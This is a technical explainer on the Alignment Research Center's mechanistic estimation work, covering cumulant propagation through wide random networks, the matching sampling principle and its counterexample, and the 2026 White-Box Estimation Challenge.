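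We can find the best g̃ with linear algebra, using the kernel K(x, x′), which is the average of f(x)f(x′) over random f. K has eigenfunctions, just as a covariance matrix has eigenvectors. Each eigenfunction is a pattern over the inputs, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly a random f tends to overlap with that pattern. The best g̃ of a given size is the projection of g onto the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. Its mean squared error is at most the largest omitted eigenvalue times the mean square of the discarded part of g.

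For random halfspaces, symmetry nearly determines the eigenfunctions. The directions are equally likely to point anywhere, so rotation leaves K unchanged. On the unit sphere, all patterns of the same degree j therefore share one eigenvalue. There are about nʲ/j! independent patterns of degree j, and the eigenvalues across all degrees sum to the mean square of f, so each eigenvalue at degree j is at most about j!/nʲ times that mean square. A random f therefore hardly overlaps with any particular high-degree pattern, even though these patterns together may hold much of g's weight.

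Rotational symmetry also makes the errors from different rounds uncorrelated. Adding them up gives a total mean squared error of at most about 2⁻ᵏ · (d + 1)!/n^(d+1), compared with about 2⁻ᵏ/N for N samples. When d = 0, the algorithm always answers 2⁻ᵏ, which is at least about as accurate as using n samples. When d = 1, it also keeps the linear terms, which makes it at least about as accurate as using n²/2 samples, or 5,000 when n = 100. At ARC's choice of d, n^(d+1) is larger than 1/ε², so the algorithm matches sampling up to a factor that depends only on d.

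This guarantee is much less impressive for rare events, where always estimating 0 can be more accurate than sampling. For example, with 30 halfspaces in 100 dimensions, the average probability is about 10⁻⁹, while an estimate from ten thousand samples has a root mean squared error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The symmetry argument also depends on the directions having no preferred orientation. ARC believes it has solved, apart from some details, the case where the directions are drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and the same variance in every direction except along μ. It has no general solution for other covariances, and none for directions produced by a learning algorithm.

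### Random formulas and permanents

A 3-SAT formula is a list of k clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". Each clause equals 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise, so counting the formula's satisfying assignments amounts to finding the mean of the product of its clauses. A clause on three variables has only eight Fourier terms, a constant of 7/8 and seven others with coefficients of 1/8 or −1/8. If no two clauses shared a variable, the fraction of satisfying assignments would be (7/8)ᵏ.

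Suppose that one clause requires at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ to be true, and another requires x₁ to be false, or x₄ or x₅ to be true. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of 49/64 that a random assignment satisfies both. Their Fourier expansions share the term x₁, with coefficients 1/8 and −1/8, so Plancherel's identity adds the product −1/64 and lowers the probability to 48/64. This is exact because each clause fails on one eighth of assignments, and they can't both fail, since the first fails only when x₁ is false and the second only when x₁ is true.

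In a random formula, each condition is as likely to require true as false, so the eigenfunctions of K are the parities. The low-degree parities matter most, since a random clause contains any given variable with probability 3/n but any given pair with probability only 6/(n(n − 1)). The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that its estimator roughly matches or outperforms sampling on random 3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors, as it does for halfspaces. ARC also has an alternative algorithm for 3-SAT that simulates random walks. It works for products of functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients of any magnitude, as long as their signs are random.

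These methods have worked less well for permanents. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is the determinant without the minus signs, so it sums the products of entries over all n! ways to pick one entry from each row and each column. The editorial introduction to Barvinok's *Approximating permanents and hafnians* (2017) explains that the permanent of a suitable 0/1 matrix counts the perfect matchings of a graph, and that Leslie Valiant proved permanents are hard to compute exactly. Dividing the permanent by n! gives the average, over random permutations, of a product with one factor from each row.

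In 2025, ARC listed random permanents with entries of ±1 among the problems it had solved. The 2026 post explains that they are trivial. Any two different permutations pick different entries in at least two rows, so the product of their terms contains independent random signs that don't cancel, and it averages to zero. The n! terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their average has a mean square of 1/n!. Answering 0 takes no computation and has a mean squared error of 1/n!, whereas sampling N permutations has a mean squared error of about 1/N. For a 10-by-10 matrix, sampling would need about 3.6 million permutations to match that.

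With entries of 0 and 1, the terms of the permanent are positively correlated, because two permutations that pick the same 1 are both more likely to give a nonzero product. The random variation in the number of 1s alone contributes a correction whose standard deviation is as large as the expected permanent, n!/2ⁿ. The symmetry of the problem also does not quite fit the framework that handles halfspaces and 3-SAT. The permanent of a 0/1 matrix is the one case in which the Alignment Research Center says its estimator remains further behind sampling.

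### The matching sampling principle

The factors in all of these problems are random, so an estimator has no hidden structure to miss. A trained network may contain a lot of hidden structure, which is why the matching sampling principle gives the estimator an explanation to use.

The full principle concerns an architecture M that has parameters θ and takes a *context* c and a random input x. Every architecture should have a mechanistic estimator, and every θ should have an *explanation* at most proportional in length to θ. Given that explanation, the estimator should match sampling's time and squared error at every tolerance ε, with the errors averaged over random contexts.

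A small logical circuit illustrates the purpose of an explanation. Suppose the output is true when x₁ and x₂ are both true and x₂ and x₃ are both true. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a probability of 1/16, but the correct probability is 1/8. The explanation for the difference is that both conditions use x₂.

Some facts have no such reason behind them. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that depends on only ten of them and happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible patterns. The explanation should include which ten bits matter, but the 49% is an accident that the estimator has to find by checking the patterns. If it has time to check only 512, it should count the rest as half ones and half zeros, which makes its error somewhat smaller than that of sampling but of the same order. Because of cases like this, the conjecture is only that the estimator can match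 sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which should have more structure to exploit.

The random context prevents the explanation from stating the expected output for the estimator to copy. Because the explanation is fixed before the context is drawn, it would need a separate answer for every context, and a table of these answers would usually exceed the length limit. The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts, since a context could encode an arbitrary computer program and no fixed explanation could cover the worst cases. In the halfspace problem, the directions are the context and θ is empty, so the estimator needs no explanation.

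Because an explanation may exist but be impossible to find, ARC also proposes a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm follows training and builds the explanation alongside the network, in time at most proportional to training time. Little evidence supports this version. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, writes that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple ones would be "a huge red flag".

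The principle, if it holds, also covers randomized estimators that are far more accurate than averaging random outputs. One can treat such an estimator as the architecture and its coin flips as the random input. The principle then implies that a mechanistic method can match the estimator in the same time, given a suitable explanation. Wu and colleagues conjecture something similar for any estimation procedure, provided that the mechanistic method has access to how training produced the parameters. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

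The principle's weak point is the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define. Winer extends the rule against treating unseen behavior like seen behavior to "any object", including a network's internal parts. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the estimator is not allowed to conclude that they are correlated in general, even if the samples came from a model of an earlier layer that the estimator derived from the weights.

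The rule allows randomness. An estimator for the ±1 permanent could choose N permutations at random, compute their terms, and count all the others as zero. This is mechanistic, because it makes no inference from the terms it has computed to the ones it hasn't. Estimating the answer by averaging the same N terms would be sampling. A mechanistic explanation also doesn't have to make sense to people. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be formal objects that may be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible.

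### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

Researchers who want AI systems to search for estimators need a criterion that a program can check, which an informal definition doesn't provide. In 2026, ARC tried to supply one by requiring estimators to do slightly better than match sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposed measure, an estimator's *cumulative squared error*, which is its squared error added up over larger and larger computing budgets. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. For an estimator's total to be finite, its squared error must shrink faster than that, by roughly a logarithmic factor. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total.

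For example, if we compute N of the n! terms of the ±1 permanent and count the rest as zero, the mean squared error is (n! − N)/(n!)². Summing this error from N = 0 to N = n! gives about 1/2, however large the matrix is.

Hilton and colleagues found estimators with a finite total for three less trivial problems. The first is the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula with k conditions per clause, where they used the method for random products. The second is the contraction of random tensors, which means multiplying arrays of random numbers and summing over their shared indices, as matrix multiplication does for two-dimensional arrays. The third is the covariance of the output of a chain of linear maps, where the estimator works even for the worst choice of maps.

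About six months into the work, as ARC was about to release its paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a proof-checking language. The construction sends each input through many layers of random maps between a fixed set of states, and the output depends on which half of the states the input ends up in. Paths that meet under the same maps stay together afterwards, so an algorithm can save stretches of path in advance and jump ahead whenever a new path meets a saved one.

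The counterexample strictly disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how many times an estimator looks up values of a random function. Extending it to ordinary running time may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute, so Hilton and colleagues call the main conjecture "very likely false". They are confident that the counterexample is a fundamental obstacle and does not merely depend on the conjecture's wording.

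Even if the conjecture had been true, it would have given an imperfect test. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods replace random inputs with points spread evenly over the input space. They can be far more accurate than plain sampling, although Owen (2024) notes in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* that it is harder to tell how accurate a given estimate is. They often have the same advantage over sampling that ARC was looking for, but they are not mechanistic, because they still extrapolate from the inputs they try.

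ARC still sometimes gives AI systems this criterion as a rough guide, but no longer prioritizes the research. Hilton and colleagues estimate that the work took about a person-year and call it a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. They consider the result only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not contradict. But the counterexample leaves the principle's undefined term without a formal substitute, so there is no clear way to prove or refute the principle.

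## The mean output of a wide random network

A deep network feeds each layer's output into the next, so an estimator has to carry a description of the activations from layer to layer. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues showed how to do this accurately for fully connected networks with random weights. Their method never runs the network on an input. If the network is wide enough for its depth, the method reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

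The networks have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies an activation function, by default ReLU, to every entry. A final weight matrix produces the outputs. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The factor of 2 makes up for the ReLU, which halves the mean square of a symmetric input. In a wide network with one hidden layer, the mean of an output neuron is typically about 0.8 from zero, with a sign and exact size that depend on the weights. The output's standard deviation across inputs is about 1.2.

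ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the research program to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights.

### Earlier work on variances and covariances

Researchers have been pushing Gaussian distributions through neural networks since the 1990s, often to find out how uncertain an output is when the input is noisy. Frey and Hinton (1998), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, used the mean and variance of a single unit's output under a Gaussian input, for step functions, rectified units and several others. If the input to a ReLU has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean output is

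μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t. Frey and Hinton were training generative models of images, and they approximated the hidden units as independent Gaussians, so means and variances were all they needed.

In 2018, Gast and Roth carried means and variances through a whole network, layer by layer, but left out the covariances between neurons. These covariances matter because neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so their outputs can be correlated, and the next layer sums those outputs. If a neuron sums two ReLU outputs that each have variance 0.341, the sum has variance 0.682 when the two are uncorrelated and 1.363 when they are identical. Bibi and colleagues found a formula for the covariance of two ReLU outputs in the same year, but it required both inputs to have mean zero.

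Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, removed that restriction and covered other activation functions as well. Suppose the inputs to two neurons are jointly Gaussian with covariance C. The covariance of their outputs is then

h₁h₁′·C + h₂h₂′·C²/2! + h₃h₃′·C³/3! + …,

where h_k and h_k′ are the degree-k Hermite coefficients of the activation function for the two neurons. For a neuron with activation function g and Gaussian input Y, the coefficient is

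h_k = E[g(Y) · He_k((Y − μ)/σ)] / σᵏ.

These coefficients are not divided by √(k!), so for a standard Gaussian input the weight at degree k is h_k²/k!. Differentiating the neuron's mean output k times with respect to μ also gives h_k, and Wright and colleagues wrote their theorem this way. For a ReLU, h₁ is the probability that the neuron is active, so the leading term of the series is the covariance of the inputs multiplied by each neuron's probability of being active.

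With one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the input to every hidden neuron is exactly Gaussian. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) uses this to derive the exact mean and variance of the output of a one-layer ReLU network. Neurons in deeper layers receive ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian. Wright and colleagues still treat the weighted sums as Gaussian, and justify this loosely by the central limit theorem. This approximation causes an error that remains even when the covariances are computed more precisely.

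Wu and colleagues reduce that error by tracking how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed the basic method, *cumulant propagation*, for arithmetic circuits in 2022. Fischer and colleagues explained how to apply it to neural networks the same year, although they implemented and analyzed only means and covariances.

### Cumulants

A *cumulant* is a statistic of one or more random variables that measures what they do jointly, beyond what smaller groups of them already account for. The first-order cumulant κ(X₁) is the mean, and the second-order cumulant κ(X₁, X₂) is the covariance. The *partition formula* defines the rest. To get the average of a product of variables, list every way of splitting the variables into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. For three variables there are five ways:

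E[X₁X₂X₃] = κ(X₁, X₂, X₃) + κ(X₁)κ(X₂, X₃) + κ(X₂)κ(X₁, X₃) + κ(X₃)κ(X₁, X₂) + κ(X₁)κ(X₂)κ(X₃).

Everything on the right except κ(X₁, X₂, X₃) involves only lower orders, so we can solve for the third-order cumulant, then for the fourth, and so on.

For Gaussian variables, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero. The three signs of a random even-parity string are a simple non-Gaussian case. Each sign has mean 0 and each pair has covariance 0, but the product of all three is always 1, so their third-order cumulant is 1. A variable may also appear more than once in a cumulant. For a variable X with mean 0, κ(X, X, X, X) = E[X⁴] − 3·E[X²]². The factor of 3 is the number of ways to split four copies of X into pairs. The cumulant is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for a sign that is ±1 with equal probability.

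The algorithm fixes a maximum order K and carries estimates of all cumulants up to that order through the network. It starts from the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants. When it reaches the outputs, the first-order cumulants are its estimate of the expected output.

### The matrix step and the activation step

Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes cumulants in a simple way. If Z = WX, each third-order cumulant of Z is a weighted sum of those of X:

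κ(Z_i, Z_j, Z_k) = Σ W_ia · W_jb · W_kc · κ(X_a, X_b, X_c),

where the sum runs over all a, b and c. Other orders follow the same pattern. This step introduces no error of its own, but it is expensive, because a table of order-r cumulants has nʳ entries. Applying the matrix to one index at a time takes time of order n^(r+1).

The activation step is cheaper in principle but requires an approximation. For a single neuron with input Z, the mean output is

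E[g(Z)] = h₀ + h₃·κ₃/3! + h₄·κ₄/4! + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the cumulants of three and four copies of Z. The term h₀ is the mean output that a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give. The remaining terms correct for the shape of the distribution.

For several neurons, Wu and colleagues derive a formula that sums over diagrams. Each diagram gives every neuron some number of legs and joins the legs into groups. A neuron with k legs contributes h_k/k!, and each group contributes the cumulant of the neurons whose legs it joins. The diagram must be connected. No group of one or two legs may lie entirely on one neuron, because the Hermite coefficients already account for that neuron's mean and variance. If the inputs are Gaussian, only pairs of legs from different neurons contribute, and for two neurons the sum reduces to the series of Wright and colleagues.

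The full sum is infinite for most activation functions. The algorithm keeps the diagrams that shrink too slowly with width to ignore and drops the others. For K = 2, this leaves a short procedure. At each layer:

1. Multiply the mean vector by W, and the covariance matrix by W on the left and its transpose on the right.
2. For each neuron, compute the average of g, the average of g² and the coefficient h₁, treating the neuron's input as Gaussian.
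3. Set the new mean to the average of g, and the new variance to the average of g² minus the square of that mean.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by their two h₁ values.

### One ReLU layer in numbers

For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the first few Hermite coefficients are

| Degree k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_k | 1/√(2π) | 1/2 | 1/√(2π) | 0 | −1/√(2π) |
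| Value | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0 | −0.399 |

Take two such neurons in a network of width 256. Their inputs have a typical correlation of 1/√256, or 1/16, because their weights are independent. The series for the covariance of their outputs begins

(1/4)·(1/16) + (1/4π)·(1/16)² = 0.015625 + 0.000311 = 0.015936.

The degree-3 term is zero and the degree-4 term is about 0.0000001, so the sum of the other two terms is accurate to within about one part in 100,000. With K = 2 the algorithm keeps only the term 0.015625, which is 2% too low, and with K = 3 it keeps both. Kuang and Lin (2026) compute such covariances exactly, which would make little difference in a wide random network.

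A ReLU layer also turns Gaussian inputs into non-Gaussian outputs. For three neurons whose inputs have pairwise covariances C₁₂, C₁₃ and C₂₃, the largest part of the third-order cumulant of the outputs is

h₁²·h₂·(C₁₂C₁₃ + C₁₂C₂₃ + C₁₃C₂₃).

If all three correlations are 1/16, this is about 0.0012. The value is small, but the layer has millions of such triples.

To see how these cumulants affect the next layer, suppose a neuron there adds the outputs of the two ReLUs. Its input has mean 0.798 and variance 0.714. A Gaussian with that mean and variance is sometimes negative, and passing it through another ReLU gives a mean of 0.876. The real input is a sum of ReLU outputs and can't be negative, so the second ReLU leaves it unchanged. The true mean is therefore 0.798, and the Gaussian estimate is 0.078 too high. The input's third-order cumulant is about 0.73, and h₃, which is zero only when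 the input's mean is zero, is now −0.338. Including the correction h₃·κ₃/3! lowers the estimate to 0.835 and roughly halves the error to 0.037. In a wide network, a neuron adds up hundreds of activations with weights of random sign, so its input is much closer to Gaussian and small corrections are enough.

### Neurons that appear more than once

The series is accurate for two different neurons because their correlation is small and each successive term contains a higher power of it. A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so the correlation is 1 and the terms are just the ReLU's weights at each degree: 0.250, 0.080, 0, 0.007 and so on. Through degree 4 they add up to 0.336, just over 1% below the true variance of 0.3408. This shortfall is the same at width 256 as at width one million.

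Keeping only the degree-1 term, as the K = 2 algorithm does for pairs, would give a variance of 0.25. The estimated mean output of a next-layer neuron whose input has mean near zero would then be about 14% too low, even in a wider network, because a ReLU's mean output is proportional to the standard deviation of its input when that input has mean zero.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by treating powers of the activation function as activation functions themselves. A single neuron's average squared output is a one-dimensional integral, which for the standard ReLU equals exactly 1/2. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/(2π), gives the correct variance of 0.3408 with no series at all. The same idea works for higher orders. For two different neurons with outputs X₁ and X₂,

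κ(X₁, X₁, X₂) = Cov(X₁², X₂) − 2·E[X₁]·Cov(X₁, X₂).

Both covariances on the right involve two different neurons, so their series converge quickly. Where a neuron is squared, the series uses the Hermite coefficients of the squared ReLU. The researchers use the term *power cumulants* for cumulants like these, whose neurons are all different but may be raised to powers.

Repeated neurons also affect which cumulants are safe to drop. Suppose for simplicity that the activations in one layer are independent. An order-r cumulant in the next layer is then a sum of n terms, each containing a product of r weights of size about 1/√n. If the signs of these products are random, the terms largely cancel, and the sum has a mean square of order n^(1−r). But if every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times, the weights form squares, so the products are all positive and the terms don't cancel.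 The mean square is then of order n^(2−r), larger by a factor of n. Wu and colleagues prove the same bounds for polynomial activation functions without assuming independence.

To reach a mean squared error of order 1/n^K, the algorithm can drop any cumulant whose mean square is of that order or smaller. This covers every cumulant above order K, except that when K is odd, the algorithm must keep the cumulants of order K + 1 in which each neuron appears an even number of times. When K = 1, for example, it must keep the variances but can drop the covariances between different neurons.

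The algorithm doesn't have to track all of these exceptions separately. A random weight matrix mixes the activations so thoroughly that every neuron in the next layer has nearly the same input variance, about 2/n times the sum of all the variances in the current layer. The algorithm needs only that sum, the *trace* of the covariance matrix. For K = 3, it likewise tracks one extra number, the sum of κ(X_a, X_a, X_b, X_b) over all pairs a and b. An "augmented" version keeps more of the cumulants of order K + 1, which improves accuracy by a constant factor but takes some extra computation.

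### Running time and the two theorems

The largest table has n^K entries, so the basic algorithm takes time of order n^(K+1). For K = 3 and above, a *factorized* version gives the same estimates in time of order n^K, without writing out the full table. For K = 3, it stores three matrices A, B and C with n rows each, and represents the cumulant of neurons i, j and k as the sum of A_im · B_jm · C_km over the columns m, averaged over the six orderings of i, j and k.

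This works because the new third-order cumulants that an activation creates come mainly from products such as C₁₂C₂₃, which already have this form. The matrix step then multiplies A, B and C by W. Each layer adds 6n columns to each matrix, so later layers take longer, and the total time is of order n³L² instead of the basic algorithm's n⁴L. Factorization is therefore faster only when the network is shallow relative to its width.

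The table compares the algorithms with sampling for a fixed depth, leaving out constant factors. For sampling, it gives the time needed to match the error in the same row.

| K | Mean squared error | Basic algorithm | Factorized version | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

At these error levels, the basic algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n. But K has to be a whole number, so reaching an error slightly below 1/n² requires K = 3 and all the computation needed for an error of 1/n³, while sampling needs only a few more runs. In that case the basic algorithm has no advantage over sampling, but the factorized version is still faster than sampling by a factor of n.

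The two theorems cover every error level, so they state these worst cases. Both assume a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n, and a width that grows without limit. The target error ε² may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Under these conditions, Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε², averaged over the random weights, in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the factorized version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling.

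The theorems require polynomial activations, so they don't apply to the ReLU networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues expect the results to extend to ReLU but have not completed a proof. The sum over diagrams is finite for polynomials but infinite for other functions, and they do not expect the infinite sum to converge at a fixed width. They expect only that any fixed truncation becomes more accurate as the width grows. Raising K at a fixed width may therefore eventually stop helping, whereas taking more samples always helps. It is an open question whether any method of this kind can match sampling on a narrow network as the permitted error goes to zero.

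The theorems also absorb the effect of depth into their constants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of a single output, is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends only on K. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 16 when K = 4. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way. ARC lists the case where depth grows in proportion to width as unsolved.

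### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms with K from 1 to 4 on ReLU networks with widths of up to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They used five sets of random weights for each configuration. To find the true means, they ran each network on 2³⁴ random inputs, about 17 billion, far more than any of the algorithms' compute limits would allow. They measured computation in floating-point operations, which are individual additions and multiplications. K = 1 takes about as many operations as running the network twice, and K = 2 takes as many as several hundred runs.

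At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, their error was roughly 10 to 100 times lower, and for some numbers of operations it was more than 100 times lower. Sampling's error is inversely proportional to the number of operations, so sampling would need 100 times as many operations to reduce its error by a factor of 100. With 8 hidden layers, the factorized versions had a higher error than sampling once K reached 4. The theory predicts that their error would again be lower than sampling's in a wider network.

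The errors also changed with width and depth roughly as expected. In networks with 4 hidden layers, the error fell in proportion to 1/n^K once the networks were wide enough. At small widths the algorithms did poorly, especially in deep networks, and a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse. At width 256, the error grew roughly in proportion to L^K in the deeper networks, which supports the conjecture about depth.

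In an ablation, the researchers removed both the power cumulants and the extra trace, which account for repeated neurons. The error then stopped shrinking with width, as their analysis had predicted, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. Without these corrections, the variances are wrong by a fixed percentage, and tracking more cumulants does not make up for that.

Quasi-Monte Carlo, a stronger form of sampling that uses evenly spread inputs from a scrambled Sobol sequence, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. At 2 and 4 hidden layers, this was much less than the improvement from the best versions of cumulant propagation.

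The results were similar for the activation functions GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and tanh. The tanh networks needed bias terms, because without them every expected output is zero by symmetry. The researchers computed the Hermite coefficients of both functions numerically, by evaluating each function at 100 chosen points and taking a weighted average. They concede that this is arguably not mechanistic, since it infers an integral from a limited number of values. But the numerical integration applies only to functions of one variable, and the algorithm still never runs the network on an input. In another test, they replaced the final ReLU with a threshold to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs.

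The gains are smaller in actual running time. On Nvidia B200 GPUs, the algorithms still beat sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, but they generally did worse than expected from the operation counts, and ARC says they often lose to sampling. Most of the time goes to a small fraction of the operations, which run as slow Python code. The counts also leave out duplicate work in the current code. A cumulant doesn't depend on the order of its neurons, so a full table stores the same value many times. For the matrix step on a table of fourth-order cumulants, the adjusted count for wide networks is only about 5/32 of the operations the code performs. Better software could probably recover much of this, but nobody has yet shown that the 100-fold advantage in operations carries over to running time.

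### Training on the estimate

The algorithm's estimate is differentiable in the weights, so gradient descent can lower an estimated loss. Wu and colleagues tried this in a small *distillation* task, in which a student network learns to imitate a fixed teacher. The teacher had random weights and width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs over Gaussian inputs.

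To estimate this loss, the researchers treated the two networks as one network with 24 neurons per layer, with no connections between the two parts and the same input fed to both. They then ran the K = 2 algorithm on the combined network. If A and B are corresponding outputs of the teacher and the student,

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B),

so means and covariances are enough to compute the loss. The covariance between the two networks matters most here, since a student could match every mean and variance of the teacher without imitating it on individual inputs.

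The student learned to imitate part of the teacher's behavior without training on any examples. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with 36 random inputs per step and a similar number of operations, worked slightly better. One likely reason is that sampling errors vary randomly from step to step and tend to cancel out over training, while the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic and can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step.

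Training also moves the weights away from the random distribution the theory depends on. The size estimates that justify dropping high-order cumulants rely on weights with random signs cancelling one another. Training can align the weights so that they don't cancel, and ARC expects particular high-order cumulants could then become important. The number of possible cumulants grows so quickly with order that the algorithm can't track them all.

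ARC proposes giving the algorithm *advice* about which cumulants to track, and updating that advice after every training step. The advice might describe a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical sample, so the algorithm could treat whatever the description leaves out as random. ARC does not think this idea works quite as stated, and is still looking for a version that does.

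## The 2026 contest on deep random networks

Cumulant propagation loses its advantage over sampling as networks get deeper. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, opened a public contest to find better algorithms, with more than $150,000 in prizes. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organizers strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

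The first networks that carried prizes were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best documented entries ran these networks on carefully chosen inputs. The organizers then switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and an entry based on cumulants beat sampling by a factor of about 200.

### Task, budget and score

An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean output of every neuron over standard Gaussian inputs. The networks are the ones Wu and colleagues studied, without the last linear layer. Only the estimates for the final remaining layer count towards the ranking. AIcrowd compares the estimates with averages over a billion random inputs per network. These averages have a squared error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ (according to AIcrowd's *ground truth* page), far below the error of any entry described here.

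The shapes and budgets come from two AIcrowd announcements, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| Round | Width | Layers | Depth divided by width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

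In every round, the budget allows about 65,000 forward passes. If an entry exceeds the budget on a network, its prediction for that network is set to zero. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, where any fraction below 0.1 counts as 0.1. Lower scores are better.

For plain sampling, this score doesn't depend on the number of samples N once N is above 6,500. If a single output has variance V, then N samples have an error of V/N and use N/65,000 of the budget, so the product is V/65,000, which was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 1. To beat plain sampling, an entrant had to get more accuracy from each forward pass, use less compute per pass, or avoid forward passes entirely.

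AIcrowd closed submissions on 17 October 2026. The prize ranking depends on a private re-run on fresh networks, but the scores below are public scores or entrants' own measurements. Most entrants wrote their code with language models, and many published under usernames. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry mentions another participant's finding that the fifty public Phase 1 networks were unusually easy, with a set this easy expected in about one draw in five hundred. Methods tuned on these networks may therefore do worse in the re-run.

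### Evenly spread directions

A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles. The length of a Gaussian input can therefore be averaged separately from its direction, and the expected output equals the average input length (about 15.98 in 256 dimensions) times the network's average output over the unit sphere. This identity reduces the task to averaging over directions. Several entrants started from it, including skibidi toilet (2026) in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*.

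*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used the same 66,048 directions for every network. They form 129 frames, each made of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. The frames are built from the Kerdock code, an error-correcting code, and any two of them are *mutually unbiased*, meaning that the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is always 1/16 or −1/16.

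These points are a *spherical 5-design*, so averaging any polynomial of degree at most 5 over them gives its exact average over the sphere. The points also come in opposite pairs, which cancel every term of odd degree, so the estimate's error comes only from the network's terms of degree 6, 8, 10 and so on.

The entry's squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 2.7 times lower than plain sampling achieves with the whole compute budget. Its score was 4.2 times better, because a fast matrix multiplication scheme reduced the compute used to 64% of the budget without changing the estimate. In a separate test, skye_nygaard cut the design from 129 frames to 64 and the squared error rose by a factor of 2.8, whereas halving the number of random samples in plain sampling would only double it.

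Choosing better fixed points can bring little further gain. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) summarizes two proofs, both for the limit of infinite width. Kellen Heraty proved that, at depth 32, no fixed set of at most 66,048 points with nonnegative weights can have an expected error more than about 0.023% below that of the complete design. The entrant ely2sh proved that, among sets built from perpendicular frames, those with mutually unbiased frames are the best at every depth.

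The usual estimate averages the 129 frames equally, but weights that vary from network to network could do much better. When Andrei Bulzan chose unequal weights using the true answer, the error fell by 96%. It fell by about 80% when he chose the weights on some output neurons and tested them on others. But the adjustment he could compute without knowing the answer removed only about 1% of the error. The leading entry at the end of Phase 1, by ednacob, had a squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the complete design's. ednacob had not explained how it worked.

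### Why low-degree corrections added little

Subtracting a function's nonconstant low-degree terms from each sampled output can reduce the sampling error, as it did for the three-sign majority. Statisticians call terms used this way *control variates*. In the contest, low-degree control variates helped very little when the sample points were already well chosen.

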